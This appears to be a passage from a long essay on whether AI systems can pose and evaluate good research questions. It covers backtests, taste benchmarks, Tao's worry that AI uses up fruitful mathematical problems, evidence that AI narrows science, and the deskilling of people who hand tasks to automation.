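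The survey is weak evidence about what machines can do, because an F-0 result is by definition one where a person gave the AI the problem. Tian and Narayanan chose their cases as illustrations, and they worry that researchers may not want to disclose that a machine posed their question. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, whose instructions named no field or topic, would probably count as F-2. So machines can originate questions, but people in this field have mostly given them problems to solve.

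When a company says that its AI made a discovery, it can be hard to establish where the question came from. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to the New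 York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The discovery would be F-2 if Anthropic's staff told the agents only to look for something interesting, and F-1 or F-0 if they named the kind of enzyme to look for. An outsider would need the full instructions and the agents' logs to tell which happened, and a published paper rarely includes either.

### Scoring questions against later science

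Whoever deserves the credit for a question, it is possible to check whether scientists later found it worth pursuing. A *historical backtest* does this with questions that a system generates only from old literature. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, describes the procedure and applies it to research on the atmospheres of planets around other stars:

1. Choose a cutoff date, here the end of 2020.
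2. Give the system only papers from before that date.
3. Freeze its questions, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.
4. Collect papers from after the cutoff, here from 2021 to 2026.
5. For each question, find the eight later papers whose titles and abstracts are most similar to it.
6. Have a judge read those eight abstracts and decide whether scientists answered the question, partly addressed it, asked it themselves without answering it, or ignored it. The judge also decides whether later work supported or refuted the question's premise.

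The judge in the main test was GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI.

One question was about the planet HD 209458 b, where two astronomers had reported surprisingly little water in the atmosphere in 2017. The frozen question was whether the planet really had so little water or the low figure was an artefact of the analysis. By 2025 three independent analyses had found an ordinary amount. Mao counts this as the best possible outcome, because the question challenged a published result that turned out to be wrong. However, the system had originally worded the question as if the low figure were correct, and a person reworded it before the freeze. The people who edited the questions knew the later literature.

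The system behind that question produced only ten questions, too few for a comparison. Mao therefore ran a larger test of simpler methods, with 125 questions from each. One method gave GPT-4.1 a sample of old abstracts and asked it for the most valuable open questions. Another used a program with no language model to find pairs of abstracts that seemed to conflict, such as one reporting a molecule on a planet and another reporting that it wasn't found. GPT-4.1 then only phrased each conflict as a question.

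| Source of the questions | Taken up at all | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicts, phrased by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| The same conflicts, phrased by a fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| "Does this result hold?", for highly cited papers | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| "Does this result hold?", for random papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Open questions from review papers (49 questions) | 92% | 22% | 0% |

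Later papers took up nearly all of the questions GPT-4.1 produced by itself but answered few of them. Those questions were broad, and only 5% named a particular planet or other object, compared with 95% of the questions based on conflicts. For example, almost any paper in the field bears on how clouds affect what astronomers can see, but no single paper settles it. On the stricter test of whether the questions were answered, GPT-4.1 did no better than the template for random papers, since the difference between 15% and 11% could easily be chance.

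The second and third rows of the table separate problem finding from question formulation. Both methods started from the same conflicts, so the difference in their results comes from the wording. Later work refuted the premises of questions phrased by GPT-4.1 about five times as often as those of questions phrased with the template. The program was much cruder than a language model, but it supplied the specific thing to ask about that GPT-4.1 lacked.

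GPT-4.1 was trained on papers up to the middle of 2024, so it might have recalled later findings instead of predicting them. Mao checked this by repeating the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions per method each time. The questions based on conflicts led to 6, 3, 6 and 5 refuted premises. The last period came after the model's training, so memory cannot explain the whole result. Direct prompting led to only two refutations, both from the 2010 cutoff, for which the training data included the most later research.

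The labels themselves are much less reliable than the table suggests. Two human raters labelled 90 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them, and chose the same label only a little over 40% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced roughly 30% agreement here, so κ is about (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. One rater was a professional annotation team, and the other was first author on one of the systems under test. Two of the newest models agreed with each other far more, at 0.60, so checking the judge only against other models would have made the labels look fairly sound. In another check, Mao gave the judge papers that belonged to a different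 question, and 20% of the time it still labeled the question as taken up by scientists.

The 39% figure therefore means little by itself. The comparison with direct prompting is more reliable, because the same judge scored both methods, and two other models ranked the methods in the same order when Mao used them as judges. But Mao is an independent researcher who built one of the systems in the study, and all the evidence comes from one area of astronomy. Another group would need to repeat the study before anyone relied on the result.

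The last row of the table is the closest to a comparison with humans, since people wrote those questions in review papers. The conflict-based questions were answered more often, but that doesn't make them better, because a low answer rate can also mean the questions are ambitious. Astronomers can settle in a few years whether a planet has water, while a question about how planets form may stay open for a century and guide a whole field's research in the meantime.

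A program that looks for conflicts also finds questions that people could easily see for themselves, such as one raised by two teams' disagreement about a planet's water. Mao would like to measure how many years earlier than scientists a system asked its question, but doesn't yet have the dates. Many apparent conflicts aren't real. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, which describes the system behind the question about HD 209458 b, reports that a reviewer examined 16 of the most promising conflicts out of 161 and found one genuine contradiction. In seven cases the two papers supported each other.

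### Whether machines miss the problem or the approach

In a much larger test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machines with whole research communities. The researchers gave six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

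A language model summarised each document under headings including problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then compared each human paper with the proposals most similar to it and checked whether any of them matched it under each heading. Rare matches counted for more. People working in the same area don't all have the same ideas, so Zhong and colleagues measured how well the human papers matched one another and used that as the human level. On average, the proposals reached 18% of that level for ideas and about 26% for the literature they cited.

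The proposals matched the problems and motivations of human papers far more often than their approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that machines can find the directions a community works on more easily than they can turn them into concrete approaches. If that is right, Levitt's slogan has the division of labour backwards, because machines would find plenty of reasonable things to investigate and people would be needed to work out how to investigate them.

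The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because human papers also share problems much more often than approaches. An approach is more specific, so a match is less likely whoever writes the proposal. A fairer comparison divides each figure by the same figure for human papers. The table does this for two of the models in two of the areas, using proposals that each started from an assigned topic.

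| Area | Compared with the human papers | Problems matched | Approaches matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | Other human papers | 28.3% | 4.0% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% (35% of human level) | 0.9% (22%) |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% (6%) | 0.1% (3%) |
| Code generation | Other human papers | 24.7% | 4.2% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 6.1% (25%) | 1.6% (39%) |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6% (7%) | 0.1% (3%) |

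DeepSeek's proposals come closer to people's on problems than on approaches. Llama's do so in one area, but the reverse is true in the other. Both models still fall well short of people on problems, so the results hardly show that machines have mastered problem finding.

The larger problem is that the score measures how closely a model's ideas match people's. A brilliant question would score zero if nobody else thought of it in 2026, well below a dull one that several groups pursued. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest overall ratings.

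Eleven of those reviewers rated 192 documents, half proposals and half human papers, without being told which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating for expected success was 71 for the human papers, 54 for proposals that matched a human paper, and 47 for proposals that matched none. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched ideas were mostly weaker, not ahead of their time.

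That is plausible, but the comparison favours people in two ways. The human papers describe only finished projects. Reviewers also suspected AI in 86% of their reviews of the proposals and 39% of those of the human papers, so some of the low ratings may reflect distrust. Even so, DeepSeek's proposals scored higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution, and scored lower mainly on whether they would work.

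None of the six was a leading laboratory's strongest model, and tests of stronger models suggest the opposite weakness. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed problems from AI research. The models only had to choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. If a researcher matches an expert's score with half the computing for experiments, Sherburn counts that as twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

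TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tests both choosing questions and designing studies in political science. Its test, SnyderBench, compares AI systems with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

For the best models, the evidence leans towards Levitt's view that people are still better at choosing the question. It isn't conclusive, because a model that cannot pick better questions than one of the best political scientists may still pick better ones than most of the profession. IdeaTaste's contrary finding comes from weaker models and a measure that favours conformity, so I give it less weight.

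### Choosing between proposals

A machine could rank research ideas even if people supplied all of them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, such as a complaint that a security test misses the attacks that succeed in practice. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

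Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were within the range expected by chance.

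To see what these percentages mean in practice, suppose a laboratory holds a knockout contest between eight proposals, one of which a researcher clearly prefers to the rest. Another judge picks the winner of each pair. The researcher's favourite has to win three comparisons, so if the judge agrees with the researcher on each pair with probability *p*, it wins the contest with probability *p*³. That is 12.5% if the judge is a coin toss, 22% if it is Fable 5 and 46% if it is another researcher. But the agreement rates for Fable 5 and the other researcher come from pairs with an obvious gap in quality. At the 53% agreement that researchers reached before any discussion, the favourite would win only 15% of the time.

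Human taste is therefore an unreliable standard, at least for a quick first reading. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Baig and colleagues went through the transcripts to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, and more expertise might not remove that disagreement.

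The comparison with machines is also a little unfair, since the researchers had talked to a colleague and the models had not. Some of the models' failures came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the rubric told judges not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs.

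Newer models have not closed the gap. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun from November in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so the rerun doesn't show that models are getting worse. But the rerun came in the same month as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and by Simon's argument the models' judgement should have improved too. TasteVal's results fit his argument better, since they show that models have quickly become better at choosing experiments. The most likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal's problems come with a score to aim for, while a proposal for safety research does not.

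### Why a trained judge does so much better

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, report a far better result. They trained a model to compare pairs of papers, and it picked the one with more citations 82.7% of the time. A lack of training may not fully explain the weaker results of the models in TASTE, because the two tests also differ in other ways.

Citations give a definite answer for every pair of papers, and a model can learn from millions of papers. Safety researchers' preferences are scarce and contradictory, so a model has much less to learn from and the best accuracy it can reach is lower. Finished papers also contain more clues than proposals do, because somebody has already thought the idea worth months of work and found something to report. The judge never has to recognise projects that would have come to nothing, which is a large part of a laboratory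 head's job when choosing among proposals.

Citations also partly reflect fashion, so a model that had learned only which subjects were popular would do fairly well. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, tested whether models could predict how quickly papers gather citations. Models without special training did poorly, and the paper suggests that the measure itself may be flawed.

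The trained judge shows that a machine can learn to predict which work scientists will cite, which is useful to a funder who wants to know where a field is heading. But predicting citations does not show that the machine could identify which of eight untested proposals a laboratory should drop.

Models also have trouble with the more basic judgement of whether an idea is sound. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ho and colleagues in which model judges rated unsound ideas as sound. A laboratory that relied on such a judge could end up running an appealing experiment that cannot answer its question.

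### Ideas before and after the work

An older pair of studies shows people making a similar mistake. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than a hundred language-processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated those ideas and a language model's without knowing the source of each. The raters judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible. Many people took this as a sign that machines had already caught up with humans at finding research problems.

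The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), had 43 researchers each spend more than a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. Scores fell much more for the machine's ideas than for the human ones, and the machine's lead disappeared. On several measures, the human ideas scored higher.

The models in those studies are now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do. It still matters for how to test them. A novel idea can have a practical flaw that nobody sees until they try it, and raters who read only the proposal will miss it. TASTE and the blind review in IdeaTaste both depend on such raters. A model that disagreed with the researchers in TASTE might occasionally have been right, but there is no way to tell because nobody carried out the proposals.

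### What no test has measured

People chose the starting point for all of these tests, whether a field, a body of literature, a fixed problem or a set of prompts. All the tests except TasteVal count a question or judgement as good if it agrees with later papers, experts or citation counts. TasteVal scores the results of experiments on a problem that people had chosen.

None of them tests whether a machine can notice something that the literature does not mention. A system that reads only abstracts could not have found the doctor's question, however well it ranked questions. Hospital records might have contained the pattern, so a fair test would give a machine such records without a question and see what it investigated. The search for the CRISPR-like system came closer to this because the agents worked from raw DNA sequences, but the dispute over how much people guided them makes it a poor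 test.

The tests also stop after a few years at most, which is too soon to tell whether a problem is fruitful. Erdős's question about unit distances, for example, would have counted as unanswered in a backtest with a five-year window.

Finally, hardly any test has people and machines pose questions under the same conditions. Mao has begun an experiment that no model can pass by memorizing the answers. On 17 August 2026 Mao fixed a set of 200 new questions about planetary atmospheres, to be scored in 2031 against papers published from 2027 to 2030. All 200 come from automatic methods, so unless astronomers add their own before those papers start to appear, the results will show which method produced the best questions, but not whether any method did better than people.

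## Does AI narrow or use up the supply of good questions?

A field's open questions are a shared supply that somebody has to maintain. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had to work out the most sensible version of every problem that Erdős had stated unclearly. By August 2025 he had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems. Over the previous twenty months, 111 had changed from "open" to "solved", though some of those proofs were years old and had only just been noticed.

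A student who is not good at finding problems can take one from Bloom's list. Whether a field keeps working on good questions therefore depends on the supply of questions already posed as well as on researchers' skill at finding new ones. AI could reduce that supply by using up fruitful problems faster than people replace them, a worry that comes mostly from mathematics. It could also narrow the supply by drawing researchers towards the same few subjects, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the natural sciences.

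### Tao's argument that good problems are running out

Terence Tao set out the case that AI could use up the supply of good questions in a series of Mastodon posts in September 2026. Tao (2026) answers the objection that there are infinitely many questions, such as what the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi is, by pointing out that nearly all of them are worthless. They connect to nothing else, or they are so easy or so hopeless that nobody would learn anything from trying to answer them. He compares mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water.

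Mathematicians find the few fruitful problems partly by knowing what is easy, what is hard and what is hopeless. A problem just beyond known methods is a good candidate, because solving it will probably require a better method. Mathematicians learn the limits of known methods from their own failures and those of their colleagues.

Tao writes that AI has made hard and easy problems about equally quick to solve in many areas, but that its own limits remain unclear. Problems too hard for AI certainly exist, but nobody can say which they are, because the models change so fast and the companies do not disclose the models' failures. A list of the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve for its October release would roughly show where the limits are, though a stronger model would soon make the list out of date.

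Tao concludes that AI is using up good problems while making new ones harder to find, and he now considers a promising problem the "scarce and precious resource". Levitt similarly sees questions as what people can contribute, but Tao is describing a shortage that may hurt mathematics rather than a secure job for mathematicians.

Tao sounded less alarmed a month later. In his slides for a talk, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous amounts of computation, and that the frontier will always keep expanding. This suggests that mathematics is not about to run out of problems. It is still compatible with the September posts, because a field can have plenty of unsolved problems but few that anyone recognises as fruitful.

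### How many new questions a solution leaves behind

Solutions lead to new problems, so solving problems quickly does not by itself exhaust the supply. Suppose a field has 100 fruitful problems, and each solution leads on average to *r* new ones. If the field solves *v* problems a year, the number of fruitful problems changes by (*r* − 1) × *v* each year. The numbers in the table are invented.

| New fruitful problems per solution (*r*) | 10 solutions a year | 100 solutions a year |
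|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stock runs out in 20 years | Stock runs out in 2 years |
| 0.9 | Stock runs out in 100 years | Stock runs out in 10 years |
| 1.1 | Stock grows by 1 a year | Stock grows by 10 a year |

The value of *r* determines whether the stock of questions runs out, and the speed of solving problems affects only how soon. If *r* is above 1, mathematicians have more to work on when AI solves problems faster.

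The table assumes that solving a problem immediately reveals new ones. If people took five years to see what new problems a solution raises, a field that solved 100 problems a year would use up its stock in the first year and then wait four years for more, even with *r* at 1.1. At ten a year, the stock would fall to 50 and then start to recover. So a field could run short of problems for a while just because people work through solutions more slowly than machines produce them.

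Tao's deeper worry is, in effect, that AI lowers *r*. Mathematicians used to meet new problems on the way to solving old ones. An AI system can go straight to the solution, and Tao lists "new targets located" among the things lost when it does. Cohn (2026) makes the related point in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. A correct proof that nobody understands may therefore settle a question without suggesting new ones.

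The number theorist Frank Calegari is more optimistic. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), he describes a field's central problems as the natural boundaries of what people understand, so solving them opens up new areas to explore. OpenAI's October papers barely touched the general problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with other areas. He writes that even if the papers had solved them all, it would be as naive to think number theory was finished as to think the periodic table finished chemistry.

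He admits that other fields fared worse that month. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who studies the mathematics of percolation (how connected clusters form at random), said the announcement included claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

Calegari's historical precedent supports both sides. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a plan to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. He declared the job done in 1983, but Aschbacher and Smith needed another two decades to fill one gap. Rich questions remained. John Conway's favourite was why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all. But most mathematicians turned to other subjects once the famous problem was solved. In terms of the model, *r* depends on whether anyone stays to look for the next question, and Calegari wants departments to consider this when they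 hire.

The best-documented AI result of 2026, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, opened the question of where between 1.014 and 4/3 the true exponent lies. However, Sawin found the lower bound of 1.014 after the model had finished, and several leading mathematicians gave the proof unusually close attention. Few of the hundreds of manuscripts in OpenAI's October release are likely to get as much.

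Another of Calegari's examples suggests what a solution needs to be useful in this way. Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, is irrational. Calegari says the proof has inspired him for more than thirty years because its method hints at a deeper theory, which matters much more to him than the conclusion. A machine's proof could contain a similar hint, but somebody would have to read it closely enough to notice.

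Nobody has measured *r* for human or machine solutions. One could start with problems that people solved in 2016 and problems of similar standing that AI solved in 2026, and count the new problems that later papers trace back to each.

### Whether researchers will stop sharing problems

Keeping problems secret would shrink the shared stock even if the total number of problems stayed the same. According to Tao, even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive effort to solve it with AI before the original project has had time to develop. He fears that researchers will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves.

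Some mathematicians are already becoming more guarded about sharing their work. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, reports that colleagues have told him they will no longer post papers to the main public preprint server. He now tells his own students to be extra careful about discussing unfinished work. He suspects that mathematicians used to share so freely because turning even a full outline into a proof took enormous effort. Sharing an outline is much riskier when a machine can complete it in an afternoon.

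He has also seen trainees rush papers online because they feared that others would carry out a strategy described in earlier work. Rushing makes more ideas public, but in a worse state, so the overall effect on sharing is hard to predict. His evidence is a handful of conversations over a few weeks when emotions were high. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released a result on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of fluids, on 7 September, and OpenAI announced one on the closely related Navier–Stokes equations the next day. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, argues that the profession is now responsible for protecting the ideas of graduate students and postdocs and recognising their contributions.

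Biologists have faced a similar problem. Scientists on the Human Genome Project followed the Bermuda Principles, a commitment to publish DNA sequences quickly, and the later Fort Lauderdale Agreement tried to ensure that the people who produced the data got credit. Auffinger cites these as proof that a community can change its incentives, but he does not know what the equivalent in mathematics would be. A laboratory that releases a sequence can still publish the first analysis of it, but a mathematician who gives away a good question may have nothing left to publish.

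### Asking for more than an answer

Several proposals would change what counts as success. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medalists declared that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. A few days earlier, Tao had suggested that the companies compete to announce new insights instead of solutions. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, wants universities to reward what he calls "motivated explanations". In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) would give a new and compelling explanation of this kind the sort of credit people used to get for proving an open problem.

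Tao has also proposed labeling some open problems "analysis-required", meaning that a solver would have to explain what the solution teaches as well as prove it. This directly addresses the number of questions a solution leaves behind, but the proposal has several weaknesses.

The label isn't binding, so a company could still publish a proof without analysis, and mathematicians could not then go back to not knowing the answer. Marking a problem as deserving analysis also tells others that it is promising, information that Tao thinks researchers may start to hide. Only people can judge whether an analysis is illuminating, and they may disagree, whereas a program can check a proof. An AI system can write a fluent analysis as easily as a proof, so referees would have even more to read.

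The proposal would work best where the profession controls the reward. A journal or hiring committee can refuse credit for a bare proof. That might matter to an AI company that wants mathematicians' approval, but it would not matter to one that wants a headline about a famous problem.

### What it takes to make good problems on purpose

A field could also pay for new problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried something close to this by collecting unsolved problems on which to test AI systems. The pilot release, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, had just 14 problems, all of which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each came with an explanation of its significance and difficulty, a precise prompt, and the results of some early AI attempts. The contributing mathematicians rated how much a solution would matter, from moderately interesting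 to a major breakthrough.

Each problem also needs its own program to check proposed solutions. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the work, and Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs. The main cost is experts' time, which AI has not made much cheaper. A project can attempt an existing Erdős problem for a few hundred dollars, so preparing a good problem may now take more resources than trying to solve it.

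Paying experts does not guarantee good questions, either. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the group relies on mathematicians, chiefly its editorial board, to judge which results would be significant, but it later dropped some problems as not notable. This is what one would expect if a question's value becomes clear only afterwards, and anyone who commissions problems should allow for some poor ones.

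A board member expects solutions to arrive in batches when new models come out, with long quiet periods in between. If so, a field that relied on commissioned problems would need a large reserve of unsolved ones, because a single release could use up most of them.

Epoch also needs solutions that can be checked automatically, which restricts the problems it can collect. One of its problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can quickly check a proposed grid. Conway's question about why the Monster exists could never qualify, because no program can check whether an explanation is good. This restriction makes sense for a test of AI, but it would be harmful if a whole field adopted it.

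### Evidence that science done with AI covers fewer topics

The largest study of what scientists work on when they use AI appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that had used AI and compared its labels with those of experts. It achieved an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI (precision, *P*) with the share of AI papers that the model flagged (recall, *R*):

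F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If precision and recall were equal, one in eight flagged papers would be a false alarm and the model would miss one in eight AI papers. Errors like these usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so they are unlikely to have created the differences Hao and colleagues found.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years earlier. But their work as a whole covered a 4.63% narrower range of subjects, measured by how far their papers spread out in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Interaction between scientists was also 22% lower, judging by how often papers that built on the same earlier work cited one another.

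The 4.63% gap is modest, and it is between papers that used AI and papers that did not, so it does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. The fall in interaction may matter more for the stock of questions, since people find many problems by arguing with others working on the same thing. Most of the papers also predate AI research agents, so they mainly show what happened when scientists adopted earlier tools.

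The *Nature* paper describes AI as contracting science's focus, while the project page, University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, says more carefully that AI adoption is "associated with" a contraction. This difference matters because scientists tend to use AI where data are already plentiful. If a field has ten topics and only three have large datasets, AI papers will cluster on those three and look narrow, even if nobody has changed topic. If scientists leave the other seven topics in order to use AI, the field itself narrows. Comparing AI papers with other papers cannot fully separate these cases. Following the same scientists before and after they adopted AI would be better, though they may adopt it just when they were going to change topic anyway.

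A scientist who expects to publish three times as many papers on a data-rich topic has a good reason to leave a neglected one. AI may not account for all of that difference, though, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may both adopt it earlier and publish more for other reasons.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers a cleaner test. It gave biologists predicted structures for a huge number of proteins at once, including many nobody had studied closely. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no structural information before AlphaFold with those whose structures were already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. In this case AI moved scientists towards less-studied subjects, though early-stage drug development has not yet made the same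 shift.

The availability of data may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. A tool that needs a lot of data draws researchers to topics that already have it, while AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. If this explanation is right, a funder who wants breadth should pay for datasets on neglected topics and for tools that produce such data.

### Choosing questions to suit the tool

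Economists call it *technology push* when people start from a new technology and look for uses, rather than starting from a need. Scientists can choose problems the same way, as in the search for solid-state electrolytes. An electrolyte carries ions between the two ends of a battery. Most lithium batteries use a flammable liquid electrolyte, so a solid one could be safer.

In 2024 a team from Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and conventional simulation to cut 32 million candidate battery materials down to 18. The team then made and tested the most promising family, which replaces some of the lithium with sodium. The project addressed a real need and produced a real result, but the tools helped determine the form of the question. A computer can estimate, for millions of crystal structures, whether the material is stable and how easily ions move through it. It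 is much harder to predict whether the material will stay in good contact with the electrodes after a thousand charges, or whether a factory can make it in thin, flawless sheets. Whether the battery works may depend on the answers to these harder questions, but a group that has just acquired a fast screening tool has less reason to begin with them.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could narrow the range of questions asked throughout science. They described an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. For example, a psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model can run thousands of studies, but only on behaviour that people have described in text. Researchers would gradually stop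 considering questions about how people move or what they do but never write down.

Messeri and Crockett offered this as a risk and did not measure it. Any instrument carries the same risk, since astronomers with a radio telescope ask about radio waves. But even when astronomers all look at radio waves, chemists still study other things, whereas scientists in nearly every field are adopting similar AI tools at the same time.

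### When everybody asks the same models

Researchers who ask AI for questions may also all get the same ones. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 of them were distinct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that even models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". That study did not test research questions, and both studies used models that are now old.

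A rough calculation shows how much repetition would matter. If 100 research groups each took one of 200 equally likely ideas at random, they would end up with about 79 different questions between them:

200 × (1 − (199/200)^100) ≈ 79

That loss would be tolerable, but a model suggests some ideas more often than others. If half of the groups received one of its ten most common ideas and the other half drew from the remaining 190, the groups would have only about 54 different questions.

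In IdeaTaste, human papers on the same area often shared a problem too, so AI would narrow science only if its questions overlapped more than scientists' questions already do. Groups can also reduce the overlap by giving the model data that others don't have. The doctor who noticed fewer chest infections could give an AI system her own patients' records and ask what to investigate, and ninety-nine other groups would be unlikely to get the same reply.

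## Do people lose skills they hand to machines, and is asking one of them?

A doctor who has an AI system search her patients' records for questions gets less practice at noticing things herself. If after two years she misses a pattern she would once have seen, she may have lost the skill through disuse, which is called deskilling. Or she may still have the skill but read the records less carefully because the system usually finds such patterns. A younger colleague who has always worked with the system could miss the same pattern because he never learned to see it. One way to tell these cases apart is to switch the AI off.

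| What has happened | Performance with the AI switched off | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | As good as ever, once the person has a reason to try | A reminder or an incentive |
| Deskilling | Worse than the same person's earlier performance | Practice, usually less than it took to learn the skill |
| Unformed skill | Like a beginner's | Learning the skill from the start |

Few studies last long enough to see whether people recover, so it is often unclear which of these a study has found.

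### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators of industrial plants lose their skill. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automatic system fails. Failures are rare and are the hardest cases, so the operator has to deal with them without having practised on easier ones.

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has spent years only watching the process may control it no better than a beginner. If the process starts to swing after the operator takes over, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the process or their own clumsiness.

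Thinking skills have the same weakness. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. In 1983, former manual operators still monitored many automated plants, and she warned that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. The same process occurs in the model of a research workforce that slowly loses its trained members to retirement.

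Operators can also lose their feel for what a process is doing without losing any skill. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks it, however skilled she is.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because they fail so rarely that operators get almost no practice on the job. Her paper is mostly an argument, and she did not measure how fast skills fade.

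### Pilots who noticed faults but did not always pursue them

Airline pilots are a good test case because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years in planes that largely fly themselves. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, fly a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

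Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes flew entirely by hand to stay in practice, yet the group's hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, with the autopilot and its guidance off, the pilots strayed from the assigned course in one of 48 cases and from the assigned altitude in five.

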